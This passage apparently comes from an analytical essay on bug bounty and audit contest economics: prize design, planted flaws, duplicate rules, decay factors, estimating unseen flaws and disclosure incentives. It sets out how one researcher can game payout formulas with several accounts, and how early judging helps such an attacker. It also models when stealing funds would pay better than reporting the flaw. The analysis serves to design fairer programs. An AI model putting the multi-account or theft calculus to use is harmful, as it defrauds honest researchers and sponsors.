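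For a given total, a single prize gives the highest chance that someone finds the flaw. A second prize pays out only when at least two people have found it, so it moves money away from the case where only one searcher succeeds. But a single prize can be too generous. In another example with two searchers, the sponsor values the flaw at 2 and has promised a total of 1. A single prize gives an 89% chance of success and an average net gain of 0.89. Splitting the money into prizes of 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the chance to 84% but raises the gain to 0.96, since the sponsor often keeps the second prize. A single prize of about 0.86 would work just as well, because the sponsor's mistake was promising too much.

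In the model, hiring an expert at guaranteed pay discourages some of the crowd from searching if the expert competes for the same prize. In the example with two people and high costs, adding an expert who has an 11% chance of finding the flaw reduces the overall chance of finding it from 31.1% to 29.2%. A stronger expert can more than make up for the lost searchers.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that people search either fully or not at all, that they care only about average pay, and that the flaw certainly exists. If researchers believe there is only a 50% chance that it exists, their expected pay halves, and a $100,000 prize attracts nobody, just as a $50,000 prize would for a certain flaw. A conditional pool for code that is probably clean can therefore fail to attract researchers.

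### Planting a flaw to attract searchers

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose that the sponsor also plant a flaw and offer a reward for finding it. Because the planted flaw certainly exists and can be easy to find, a dollar offered for it raises a searcher's expected pay more than a dollar offered for a real flaw, which may not exist. Finding the planted flaw has no value to the sponsor, but the people its reward attracts also look for real flaws. One planted flaw is enough, because the sponsor loses nothing by putting the whole extra reward on the easiest one to find.

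Their numerical example has two potential searchers, whose costs, converted to dollars, are spread evenly between zero and $50,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw worth $100,000 to the sponsor exists, and if it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. If the sponsor offers its whole $25,000 budget for the real flaw, it has a 5.9% chance of getting one. If it instead offers $14,286 for the real flaw and $10,714 for a planted one that every searcher will find, the chance rises to 10.5% and the expected net gain rises from about $4,400 to $5,600. With a budget above about $47,000, the planted flaw no longer helps, because the sponsor can attract enough searchers without it. Planting a flaw is most useful to sponsors with little money or a lot to lose.

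Researchers also need proof that the sponsor planted the flaw before the search and didn't relabel a real one to pay less for it. The sponsor can publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code at the start and open it at the end. The commitment reveals nothing until it is opened. Gersbach and colleagues add that the number of people who report a planted flaw indicates how many are really searching, and that a sponsor with too many reports could read the reports from those people first.

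The weak point of the proposal's model is its assumption that researchers put in either full effort or none. A real researcher can find an easy planted flaw on the first afternoon, collect the reward and leave. A planted flaw that takes several days to reach would better test whether people had read the code, but it would attract fewer of them.

### Where the money went

The zkSync Era contest of October 2023 shows that a large prize pool can attract people who find serious flaws in code that has already been audited. zkSync announced a pool of $1.1 million, then the largest ever, for code that had already been through about $5 million worth of audits. Code4rena's *zkSync Era Findings & Analysis Report* (2023) lists 72 contributors, 31,029 lines of Solidity, and 6 High-severity and 23 Medium-severity flaws. One of the High-severity flaws was in the system that proves to Ethereum that a batch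 of transactions is correct. The code did not properly check that the remainder of a division was smaller than the divisor, so a dishonest operator could have proved a false price and emptied an exchange.

A researcher named xuwinnie found five of the six Highs, four of them alone. Sherlock, which publishes researchers' records on several platforms, lists xuwinnie's earnings from the contest as $502,042. The other 71 contributors shared less than $600,000. If xuwinnie had not taken part and everyone else had done the same work, those four Highs would have gone unreported, despite the size of the pool and the number of contributors. The basic *Crowdsearch* model, in which everyone who searches is equally likely to succeed, fits this result badly. An extended version, in which abilities differ and more able researchers are willing to put in more effort, fits better. In Code4rena's interview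 *XuWinnie*, the winner describes learning to read the programming language Rust for this contest. Afterwards xuwinnie expected to take less interest in small prize pools, so one sponsor's record prize can make researchers harder for the next sponsor to attract.

Blockworks' *ChainLight saved zkSync Era from $1.9B exploit* reports that the same network paid a research team $50,000 for a critical flaw that neither the contest nor the bounty covered. In the contest, xuwinnie's earnings came to about $100,000 per High.

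| Researcher and contest | Serious flaws found | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| milotruck, Asymmetry Finance | 5 High, 2 Medium | $224 |
| milotruck, Chainlink CCIP | 3 High | $6,301 |
| milotruck, Chainlink Staking | 10 Medium | $48,798 |
| xuwinnie, NextGen | 2 High, 2 Medium | $311 |
| xuwinnie, zkSync Era | 5 High | $502,042 |

A researcher's pay depends on how many others find the same flaws, as well as on severity. In the Chainlink CCIP contest, milotruck spent nearly two full weeks and found every high-severity flaw, but received only about 3% of the $185,000 pot because others had found them too. Over 2023, milotruck entered 17 contests, reported 70 serious flaws and earned $172,078. The first ten contests brought in a total of $5,493, while five first places accounted for 87% of the year's income. milotruck didn't record the hours worked, so the hourly wage is unknown. The figures may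 also overstate typical earnings, since people are more likely to publish theirs after a good year.

Most researchers earn far less than milotruck's $2,458 per flaw. One public profile on Sherlock shows 82 serious flaws and total earnings of $12,860, or $157 per flaw. One contest paid this person 67 cents for two findings. By contrast, the top earner in Sherlock's 2025 contests made $315,084 and the runner-up made $174,532.

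In a model where people care only about average pay, someone earning 67 cents would leave. Many low earners stay to learn, or because a good ranking leads to private work, as it did for milotruck. They resemble the searchers in *Crowdsearch* whose search cost is zero, who in theory guarantee success if there are enough of them. But people who search to learn are often beginners who are unlikely to find a deep flaw, so a sponsor would need a great many of them to replace one searcher like xuwinnie.

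### Does more money find more flaws?

Contest records can't show whether a larger pool would have led auditors to find more flaws in the same code. Code4rena recommends larger pools for larger codebases, which contain more flaws. Rich sponsors also tend to buy more audits beforehand, which leaves fewer flaws for the contest. Competition varies with timing too. milotruck counted 11 contests worth about $1.2 million in July 2023 and thought awards grew because competitors were divided among so many contests.

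Even the number of searchers is uncertain. Tong found that one platform advertised 573 "participants" in a $1.2 million contest, but only 58 of them had submitted a valid finding, while a rival $1.1 million contest reported 72 participants. Contest reports also can't include the flaws that everybody missed. A fair test would offer different prizes to similar crowds searching similar code.

The closest thing to such a test is a change to a bounty with fixed prices. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Google received reports of about three more flaws a month in its most sensitive systems, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.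 Two other Google programs that had kept their prices showed no significant change. This supports the view that the higher rewards caused the increases, though something else may have changed at the same time.

The response was weaker across all flaws of High severity or above. Google's average payment for them more than tripled, from $2,292 to $7,558, but their monthly number rose only 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3. If the higher prices caused the whole increase in flaws, each additional flaw cost about $17,000, because Google also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway.

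After the rewards rose, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Experienced researchers also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the productive newcomers had come from other companies' bounty programs. If they had, some of Google's gain was a loss to those programs.

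## Duplicates: when two reports are one flaw, and what repetition reveals

A judge can reduce a researcher's award more by merging reports than by lowering a grade. On Code4rena, a High-severity finding reported by one person is worth 10 points before bonuses. If the judge lowers it to Medium, the finder keeps 3 points. If the judge instead decides that two other people reported the same flaw, each of the three gets 2.4. A contest therefore needs a definition of a duplicate that judges can apply to hundreds of reports and whose results researchers can predict.

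### One missing check, two attacks

Suppose a vault holds deposits for its users. Its withdrawal function takes three inputs: whose deposit to draw on, where to send the money, and how much to send. By mistake, the function doesn't check that the caller owns the deposit. Ana reports that a stranger can send everyone's deposits to their own address. Ben reports that a stranger can push each deposit back to its owner as soon as it arrives, so that nobody can use the vault. Ana's attack is theft, which is rated High severity. Ben's attack disables the vault without taking anyone's deposit, which is usually rated Medium.

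Under Code4rena's root-cause test, the two attacks are one flaw because adding the missing check is a reasonable fix that stops both. Sherlock would also merge them because each report identifies the root cause, an impact of at least Medium severity and a working attack.

A rival definition counts two reports as one flaw if the same fix stops both. The count then depends on which fix the sponsor picks. If the vault's developers allow withdrawals only to the deposit's owner instead of adding the check, they stop Ana's theft but not Ben's attack, so the vault counts as having two flaws. If they switch off withdrawals altogether, they stop both attacks along with any other flaw in the function. Code4rena uses the word "reasonable" to exclude repairs like these.

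The bounty platform Bugcrowd uses a version of the same-fix definition. Its *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* recommends paying for every report that makes the sponsor change its code. If ten input fields on a website each let an attacker slip commands into the database, and each needs its own repair, the sponsor owes ten rewards. Installing a filter that blocks the attacks from outside doesn't reduce the ten to one, because the faulty code remains and attackers regularly get around such filters. AI companies that block jailbreaks with filters face a similar question. In another example, fifty pages accept forged requests from other websites. If the site has no protection and one setting would switch it on everywhere, the fifty reports count as one flaw. If 45 pages have the protection and five lack it, the five count as separate flaws, so the better-protected site may owe five times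 as much.

Defining duplicates by impact would separate Ana's report from Ben's, even though the same line of code fixes both. It would also merge unrelated errors. CodeHawks' *Payouts* gives the example of two reports that users lose precision in a calculation, one because the code fails to check for an empty address and the other because it divides before multiplying. The impact is the same, but fixing one error would not fix the other.

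| Definition | One missing check, two attacks | The same check missing in ten functions | Two different errors, same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same root cause | One flaw | One or ten, at the judge's discretion | Two flaws |
| Same fix | One or two, depending on the fix | Ten, unless the functions share the faulty code | Two flaws |
| Same impact | Two flaws | One if all ten allow the same theft | One flaw |

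The root-cause definition handles the missing check best, but it leaves open how general a cause may be. Sherlock's rules allow a judge to group the same logical mistake wherever it appears, even in different contracts, but also to separate the cases if the code, the impact or the fix differs. If ten functions share a mistake and the judge groups them, a researcher who has found one earns nothing extra for listing the other nine, and a sponsor who repairs only the reported function leaves users' money at risk in the rest. Separating them rewards researchers for listing all ten, but it also rewards them for submitting near-identical reports.

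### First come, or a share for everyone

Many bounties use the winner-takes-all rule that milotruck disliked at Hats Finance. Under Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, the report with the earliest timestamp gets the reward, even if the sponsor still hasn't fixed the flaw when a duplicate arrives. Google's advice page for researchers, *Duplicates*, acknowledges that people lose weeks of work because somebody else reported the flaw days, hours or minutes earlier, and in one case seconds earlier. It advises them to report every flaw as soon as possible, even before they know how to exploit it, and to add the exploit later. This is sensible for someone in a race, but it means Google receives incomplete reports and has to triage them before anyone knows how serious the flaws are. Google also offers research grants that pay even when the researcher finds nothing.

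Bounty sponsors have a practical reason to pay only the first finder. A bounty has no closing date, so a sponsor that wanted to split a reward would have to withhold it until it had fixed the flaw and no more duplicates could arrive. Paying every finder in full would be worse, because anyone who found a flaw could tell friends about it, and each of them could claim the full reward.

A contest closes on a fixed day, and the platform can then count the duplicates and divide the money. According to Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, a finding on that platform scores the same no matter when in the contest it arrives. A researcher can therefore spend two more days on a working exploit without losing the reward. Code4rena gives the best report a 30% bonus, which makes a careful report worth more than an early one.

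Splitting a reward among duplicate reports removes the race to report first, but it reduces what each researcher earns. In the contest that *Shuttle* describes, the tool's entry finished third among the 896 researchers. It reported 34 of the 72 High and Medium flaws, including six of the eight Highs, and earned 7.24 points and $1,136, or about $33 per flaw. Even with CodeHawks' weights of 5 points for a High and 1 for a Medium, the same flaws would have been worth 58 points if nobody else had reported them.

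Some bounty platforms try to reduce duplicates by penalizing researchers who submit them. HackerOne, for example, lowers their reputation scores. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, models a sponsor that rewards only the first reporter and finds that such penalties can leave the sponsor worse off, because researchers spend more time checking their reports and less time searching. A sponsor that is bad at finding its own flaws loses more from the reduced search than it saves on triage if duplicates are few or easy to process. In the model, such a sponsor usually does better by sorting reports faster. This argument is stronger for invalid reports, which the model treats the same way as duplicates, because a researcher can test whether an exploit works but usually can't see whether somebody else has already reported it.

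### The decay factor

On most contest platforms, duplicates shrink a flaw's total points as well as splitting them. If *n* people report a flaw with severity weight *w*, each of them gets

points per finder = *w* × *d*ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*

Dividing by *n* splits the points equally. The decay factor *d*, a number below one, reduces the flaw's total points once for every report after the first. Code4rena sets *d* at 0.85, down from 0.9 in earlier years, and CodeHawks and Cantina use 0.9. Cantina's figure is inferred from its point values, which are 4.5 each for two finders of a High and 2.7 each for three. The formula on the same page would instead give them 5.6 and 3.8.

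The table applies the formula to a High worth 10 points.

| People who report it | Each gets, *d* = 0.85 | Flaw's total, *d* = 0.85 | Each gets, *d* = 0.9 | Flaw's total, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 7.23 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.22 | 1.31 | 6.56 |
| 13 | 0.11 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 2.82 |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 1.5 |

At Code4rena, nine finders of the same High share fewer points in total than the sole finder of a Medium receives. The formula depends on the number of finders but not the number of entrants, so it penalizes large contests. One High in the *Shuttle* contest let any trader drain 14–34% of the value of a liquidity position within ten transactions. Of the 896 researchers, 13 reported it, or about 1.5%. Ten entrants of the same ability would most likely have missed it. With a factor of 0.9, the 13 finders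 would share fewer points than a Medium with one finder earns.

Code4rena's example has a pool of $5,000 and two high-severity flaws. One person reports the first, and 19 people report the second. The lone finder earns $4,798.84, including the 30% bonus for the best report. The other 19 share about $201, and a full share is $17.05. If the two flaws had kept equal weight, each would have received $2,500. The difference makes some sense for the sponsor, which needs only one report to repair a flaw. But an attacker is more likely to notice the flaw that 19 people found, so the points indicate how scarce a finding is, not how urgently the sponsor should fix it.

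The factor also rewards cooperation. Code4rena counts a team's reports on the same flaw as one, so three people who team up before submitting share 10 points, while three separate reports would earn them a total of 7.23.

### Partial credit

Ben found the missing check in the vault but overlooked the theft it allowed. On Sherlock, he would still get a full share for a High-severity finding, because all duplicates take the highest severity that any of them identified. On Code4rena, he would get a full share only if he demonstrated both the root cause and the worst harm it can do. A judge there can give an incomplete report 25%, 50% or 75% credit.

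Suppose Ben gets 50% credit and the judge picks Ana's report as the best. Two reports reduce the flaw from 10 points to 8.5, and Ana's bonus raises the total to 9.78. Her credit is 1.3 and Ben's is 0.5, so she receives 1.3/1.8 of the points, or 7.06, and he receives 2.72. If Ben had received full credit, he would have got 4.25 points and Ana 5.53. Even a partial report counts as a full duplicate in the decay formula, so Ben's report reduces Ana's award by about 6 points from the 13 she would have received without it.

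Under the current formula, Ana gains what Ben loses when his report is marked down. Before a change that Code4rena (2024) announced for May 2024, marking him down would not have raised her points. In the example with 19 finders, 15 of the reports have partial credit. If all 19 had full credit, an ordinary share would be $10.42 instead of $17.05. Code4rena's rule gives researchers a good reason to work out the worst thing an attacker could do, which the sponsor also needs to know to decide what to fix first. Sherlock's rule is easier to apply, but under it a researcher who stops at the first moderate harm earns as much as one who goes on to find the theft.

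### One person, two accounts

Without the decay factor, one person could collect more than one share of a flaw's points by reporting it from several accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. If Ana and one other person found a flaw, each would get half of its points, but Ana could get two thirds by reporting it again from a second account. Code4rena introduced the factor because its early contests were open to anonymous accounts. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules*, which use the formula with a factor of 0.9, tell sponsors that reporting a flaw from several accounts "does not result in more money".

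Drastic Watermelon (2025) tested this for the audit firm Electisec in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* and found that it holds only when nobody else has reported the flaw. With a factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1, a lone finder gets 1 point from one account and 0.9 in total from two. If one other person has found the flaw, the finder gets 0.45 from one account and 2 × 0.81 ÷ 3 = 0.54 in total from two.

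To get the general condition, let *m* be the number of other finders. One account earns *d*ᵐ/(*m* + 1), and two accounts together earn 2*d*ᵐ⁺¹/(*m* + 2). Two accounts therefore earn more points when

2*d*(*m* + 1) > *m* + 2

With no other finder, a second account would gain only if *d* were above 1, so it always loses. With one other finder it gains if *d* is above 0.75, and with two if *d* is above 0.67. This threshold falls towards 0.5 as the number of finders grows, so only a factor of 0.5 or less removes the gain in every case. The table gives the points for a High worth 10, first from one account and then from two.

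| Other finders | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.85 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 → 9 (−10%) | 10 → 8.5 (−15%) | 10 → 5 (−50%) |
| 1 | 4.5 → 5.4 (+20%) | 4.25 → 4.82 (+13%) | 2.5 → 1.67 (−33%) |
| 2 | 2.7 → 3.65 (+35%) | 2.41 → 3.07 (+28%) | 0.83 → 0.63 (−25%) |
| 5 | 0.98 → 1.52 (+54%) | 0.74 → 1.08 (+46%) | 0.05 → 0.04 (−14%) |

A factor of 0.5 would penalize honest researchers. Three who independently found the same High would get 0.83 points each, instead of the 2.7 they would get with a factor of 0.9. Code4rena compromised by lowering the factor from 0.9 to 0.85, which nearly halved the largest possible gain from a Sybil attack. Such an attack reduces the other finders' shares. With a factor of 0.9, if four people have found a flaw and one of them reports it twice, the other three each lose 28% of their share.

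These figures are in points, and each point is worth more dollars when a duplicate shrinks the total. In a contest with $80,000 for serious flaws and a factor of 0.9, where other people hold 16 points from other flaws, a lone finder who adds a second account loses 10% of their points but only 6.4% of their money. If one other person has found the flaw, the second account raises the attacker's pay from $14,400 to about $17,900, or 24%. In a contest with only one serious flaw, the factor has no effect, because the finders split the whole pool regardless of their point total. If one other person has found that flaw, a second account raises the attacker's share from a half to two thirds, even with a factor of 0.5.

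HackenProof's worked example divides by the number of finders twice, so the pay falls faster than its formula implies. If HackenProof pays this way, a finder who also submits the flaw from a second account earns less when there is one other finder, and very slightly more once there are two. HackenProof's assurance to sponsors is wrong whether it pays by the formula or by the example.

The main protection for contests is that an attacker doesn't know whether anyone else has found the same flaw. Suppose a researcher with a High believes that either nobody else has found it or exactly one person has. Submitting it again from a second account gains 0.9 points if someone else has found it and loses 1 point if nobody has. With a factor of 0.9, the second account therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of another finder is above 53%. With a factor of 0.85, the chance must be above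 73%. This chance is easy to guess for a mistake that turns up in every contest and much harder for an original one. The attacker must also pass any identity checks and write two reports that don't look alike, because Code4rena's judges can reject every report that appears to be a copy of another. Drastic Watermelon concludes that these obstacles protect contests better than the formula does.

### What judging during the contest gives away

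Some platforms judge reports while the contest is still open, so a researcher may learn within days that a report is a duplicate, and of which issue. Drastic Watermelon points out that this gives a Sybil attacker the missing information. The attacker reports each finding from one account and waits. If the judge labels a High as one of three duplicates, the attacker can report it from two more accounts before the deadline. With a factor of 0.9, the attacker's points rise from 2.7 to 3.94, and each honest finder's fall from 2.7 to 1.31. The attacker risks nothing on findings that nobody else has reported, because they never use the extra accounts for those.

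Early judging lets the sponsor start planning repairs sooner and brings the results out earlier. Cantina encourages people to submit early so that the sponsor's team can comment. A platform could keep most of these benefits by letting judges and sponsors read reports as they arrive while hiding the duplicate labels until the deadline, though researchers would get less feedback.

Code4rena used to deal with the most common duplicates by disclosing them. In the first hour of a contest, researchers' automated tools competed to list the flaws that a program could detect. Code4rena shared the best list with all entrants within a day, and flaws that the best tools had found could no longer earn money. This saved a hundred people from writing up the same simple mistake and left Sybil attackers with nothing to gain from those flaws. Code4rena paused these races in 2024.

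### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The platform spends money and reading time on duplicates, but they also help it judge how thorough the search was. If nearly every flaw has several finders, the crowd has probably found most of what it can. If most flaws have only one finder, a slightly different crowd would have found other flaws.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they happened to see. Software engineers have applied related methods to code inspections since the work of Eick and colleagues, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) cites as the starting point. The most popular estimator comes from the statistician Anne Chao. Let *f*₁ be the number of flaws that exactly one researcher reported and *f*₂ the number that exactly two reported. As *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator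 of the Number of Species* explains, the number of flaws that everybody missed is then at least about

*f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

A contest with 12 flaws in the first group and 6 in the second gives 144/12, or 12 unseen flaws.

The formula follows from a model in which many researchers search independently and each flaw attracts λ finders on average. The share of flaws with no finder is then e^(−λ), the share with one is λe^(−λ), and the share with two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the one-finder share and dividing by twice the two-finder share gives e^(−λ), the share with no finder. The formula leaves out flaws with fifty finders because almost any search would have found them.

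The estimate is a minimum because some flaws in real code are much harder to find than others. Suppose the code in the example also contains 20 flaws so obscure that almost nobody could find them. They would add nothing to either count, so the estimate would remain 12 while the true number was 32. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, the estimate is accurate rather than just a minimum when the flaws with one finder and those with none have about the same chance of detection.

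Small counts make the estimate unreliable. The Numoen contest turned up seven serious flaws. Three of them had one finder each, and two had two finders each. The formula gives 9/4, or about two unseen flaws. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes a version that corrects for small samples, which gives one unseen flaw.

The estimate also depends on which reports the judge treats as duplicates. In the contest with counts of 12 and 6, suppose the judge wrongly merged two reports of different flaws. The correct counts are then 14 and 5, and the estimate rises from 12 to 19.6. If the judge instead missed that two single reports described the same flaw, the correct counts are 10 and 7, and the estimate drops to 7.1. Biologists who count microbes by their DNA have a similar problem, because a misread sequence can look like a rare new species. *Estimating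 and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes a correction. A Sybil attack, in which one person reports a unique flaw from two accounts, would also distort the estimate, changing the original counts to 11 and 7 and lowering the estimate to 8.6.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Researchers who agree to read different files produce fewer duplicates than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too high. If they all search the same way, they find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate is too low.

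AI tools have made people much more likely to search in the same way. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers keep reporting the same flaw to the security team at once, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that the kernel's founder blamed the duplicates on people running the same tools on the same code. These duplicates are useful evidence for maintainers that an attacker with the same tool could find the flaw too, but they don't reliably show that few flaws remain.

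In the extreme case, a hundred people run a tool that gives identical results every time, so each flaw has either a hundred finders or none. Both counts in Chao's formula are then zero and give no sign of unseen flaws, however many the tool misses. A mixed crowd produces a smaller error. Suppose that thirty more people, all using the same tool, join the contest with counts of 12 and 6. The tool detects half of the flaws in each group and none of the 12 that everyone had missed. The flaws it detects now have more than thirty finders each, which leaves counts of 6 and 3. The estimate falls to 6, although all 12 unseen flaws are still in the code. If the tool had also found half of the unseen flaws, the counts would be the same and the estimate would be right. The sponsor can't tell from the counts which of these has happened.

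Real AI tools give somewhat different results each time, but comparing repeated runs can still underestimate how many flaws remain. The tests in *Shuttle* include ten projects with a total of 79 known serious flaws. At one stage of the tool's development, three runs of the same version found 38 of these flaws every time, 11 in two runs and 11 in only one. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 5.5 flaws missed by all three runs, or 3.7 with the adjustment for a small number of searches in *Correspondence*, a statistical note. The actual number was 19. The estimate is closer to what the same tool would find over many more runs than to what the code contains.

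A sponsor could reduce the error by counting everyone who used the same tool as one searcher, which would require knowing which tool each person used. Code4rena's award tables record each researcher's handle, the severity of the flaw and the payment, but not the method.

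## Disclosure timing and the choice between reporting and exploiting

A researcher who finds a severe flaw decides when to tell the sponsor, and until then nobody else can fix it. Disclosure involves four moments: the researcher finds the flaw, the sponsor learns of it, the sponsor fixes it, and the public learns of it. In a contest on code that nobody uses yet, weeks can pass between these moments at little risk, because there is no money to steal. Sherlock's *How it Works for Protocols* puts the launch near the end, after the contest, the judging, the fixes and a check of the fixes.

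The same delay is dangerous once the code holds money. Suppose a vault holds $10 million and thieves would need 60 days on average to find its flaw by themselves. If their chance of finding it is the same every day, they have a 5% chance of finding it within three days and a 1 − e^(−14/60), or 21%, chance within 14 days. The expected loss is then about $490,000 if the sponsor fixes the flaw on the third day, and $2.1 million if the researcher waits until the end of a two-week contest to report it.

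Ordinary contest rules give researchers some reason to wait. Under Code4rena's formula, a report on the last day earns as much as one on the first. Reports lock two hours after submission, so a researcher who hopes to show that a bug could do more harm does better to keep working before submitting. On platforms that judge during the contest, early reports can reveal which findings are duplicates.

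| | Sponsor learns of the flaw | Sponsor fixes it | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena contest before launch | Any time up to the deadline | Usually after the contest | With the final report |
| Code4rena contest on live code | Early, if the researcher wants to be sure of payment | During the contest if severe, otherwise afterwards | With the final report |
| Fusaka contest | Early, because early reports earn more | As soon as someone reports a valid flaw | With the fix |
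| Sherlock bounty | Early, because only the first report earns money | When the sponsor is ready | After the fix, once Sherlock says it is safe |

### Rewards for reporting early

Code4rena's "live criticals" exception removes the reason to delay reporting when a contest covers contracts already in use. A report qualifies if it describes a high-severity or critical flaw in a live contract, includes a working proof of concept, and arrives before the sponsor has fixed the code or anyone has documented the flaw where researchers might see it. In a group of duplicates, only qualifying reports earn money from the pool.

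Suppose Ana and Ben both find the same severe flaw on the second day. Ana reports it at once with a working exploit, and the sponsor fixes it on the fifth day. Ben reports it on the thirteenth day and gets nothing. If the sponsor had not fixed the flaw by then, Ben would have shared the award. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on researchers to report early when they expect a quick fix, but many contracts are hard to fix quickly.

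In return, the sponsor promises to fix nothing else before the contest ends. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where a repaired flaw was, so early repairs of lesser flaws could cost honest researchers their awards. The promise protects researchers but leaves users exposed to known medium-severity flaws for up to three weeks.

Code4rena's *Live code rules* hide reports from other researchers. They also drop the appeal period unless the sponsor confirms that no report affects live code. Researchers therefore cannot contest a grade in the contests where a mistake about severity could matter most to users.

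The Ethereum Foundation chose a more open arrangement for Fusaka. It multiplied the points for a valid report by 2 in the first week and by 1.5 in the second, so a Medium reported in the first week earned the same 10 points as a High reported in the third. Developers published each fix during the contest, and duplicates counted only if they arrived before the fix became public. A researcher who waited could therefore lose the multiplier and then the whole award. Publishing fixes was fairly safe because the contest covered only code for an upgrade that was not yet active. However, only the latest code was in scope, so researchers had to keep checking their findings against new versions.

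Sherlock's audit contests, since replaced by its Audit Engine service, paid a much smaller reward for speed. According to Sherlock's *First Blood Pot*, 3% of the payouts went to the first person to report each valid flaw. The usual formula, with a decay factor of 0.9, set each flaw's share of this pot based on its severity and number of duplicate reports.

In Sherlock's example, the bonus pot is $3,000 of a $100,000 contest with two Highs and two Mediums. Alice is the first of four people to report one of the Highs and gets $417.78. Frank is the only person to report the other High and gets $2,292.35, about three quarters of the pot, although he had no competitors to beat. If the other $97,000 follows the same formula, Alice's ordinary award is about $8,600, so being first adds less than 5%. Sherlock also dated each report by its last edit, so Alice could lose her lead by improving hers.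 Such a small bonus probably changed few people's plans, but it may have encouraged them to submit a report the same evening they finished it.

### The finder's decision

The finder of a flaw in live code can also steal the money or sell the flaw to someone who will. For a person who cares only about the expected gain, reporting is better when

*B* × *p* + *R* > *L* × *k* − *C*

*B* is the bounty, and *p* is the chance that the sponsor pays it. *R* is the value of the reputation the finder gains from the report. *L* is the loot, *k* is the chance of getting away with the theft, and *C* is what the finder would pay to avoid the legal risk.

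Suppose the vault holds $10 million and has a flaw that lets an attacker empty it. Someone who reports the flaw has a 90% chance of being paid the bounty and gains reputation worth $20,000. The expected value of reporting, on the left side, is then $65,000 with a $50,000 bounty and $920,000 with a $1 million bounty. The table shows how high the chance of keeping the loot must be before theft pays better.

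| What the finder would give to avoid the legal risk | Bounty of $50,000 | Bounty of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65% | 9.2% |
| $1 million | 10.65% | 19.2% |
| $5 million | 50.65% | 59.2% |
| $10 million | Theft never pays | Theft never pays |

The larger bounty raises the threshold by 8.55 percentage points in each of the first three rows. It leads people to report instead of exploit only in a narrow band between those who would never steal and thieves who are confident of escaping. For everyone else, it mainly affects whether they search at all.

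A fixed bounty also becomes a weaker incentive to report as deposits grow. A reward of $1 million is 10% of a $10 million vault but 1% of a $100 million one. Some sponsors therefore set the reward as a percentage of the potential damage. One program on Immunefi, for Sherlock's own contracts, caps the reward for a critical flaw at 10% of the economic damage, with a minimum of $50,000. The reward could reach $1 million for a flaw that threatened $10 million, and would be the minimum for one that threatened $300,000.

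The loot from an exploit can be hard to estimate. In October 2026, Ripple paid a $250,000 bounty for a flaw in the XRP Ledger that could have created 184 times the supply of its currency, XRP (Daodu, 2026, *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug*). The blockchain investigator ZachXBT called the payment cheap and warned that the network risked losing $100 million to a future exploit (Lyon, 2026, *XRPL branded 'cheap' for paying infinite XRP exploiter just $250K*). A thief couldn't have sold that much XRP at the market price, because the sales would have made the price collapse. But if the thief could have cleared $100 million before the price collapsed, the bounty was 0.25% of the loot.

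### Whether the sponsor will pay

A posted price influences finders only to the extent that they believe it will be paid. If they think a $1 million bounty has a 5% chance of being paid, they will value it like a guaranteed $50,000. Neither side wants to go first, because the sponsor wants to read the exploit before paying, and a researcher who hands it over has nothing left to bargain with.

Bounty terms leave sponsors several ways to avoid paying. On Code4rena, a bounty report closes by default if the sponsor doesn't respond within 14 days, and the platform appoints a judge for an appeal only with the sponsor's permission. The Immunefi program lets the team decide how much to pay for a critical flaw. A sponsor can also say it already knew about the flaw, which an outsider can rarely check.

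Sherlock's bounty rules forbid a sponsor from calling a report known or duplicate without clear evidence that the flaw was publicly available before the report arrived. Both sides also agree in advance to accept the outcome of Sherlock's dispute process. In exchange, researchers give up most of their leverage. They may not exploit a flaw or threaten to, discuss it without the sponsor's consent, or disclose it before the sponsor has fixed it. The rules set no deadline for the fix, so a slow sponsor can keep a researcher silent indefinitely.

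### Making a flaw claimable before it is exploitable

Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) argue in *Enter the Hydra* that projects can rarely afford to outbid thieves, because critical flaws can sell on gray markets for ten to a hundred times the bounty. To make reporting attractive, they instead propose building the contract so that most flaws earn a bounty before anyone can use them to steal funds.

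Several teams write the same contract independently, preferably in different programming languages. A coordinating contract holds the money and passes every instruction to all the versions, which the paper calls heads. If the heads agree, the coordinating contract carries out the instruction. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the coordinating contract cancels the transaction, pays the bounty to whoever sent the instruction, and switches to an emergency mode in which the owners can return the remaining funds. Nobody has to judge the report, and the sponsor can't refuse to pay.

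To steal the money, an attacker needs an input that makes every head fail in the same way. The exploit gap, *g*, measures how much rarer such inputs are:

*g* = chance that an input exploits at least one head ÷ chance that it exploits the whole contract

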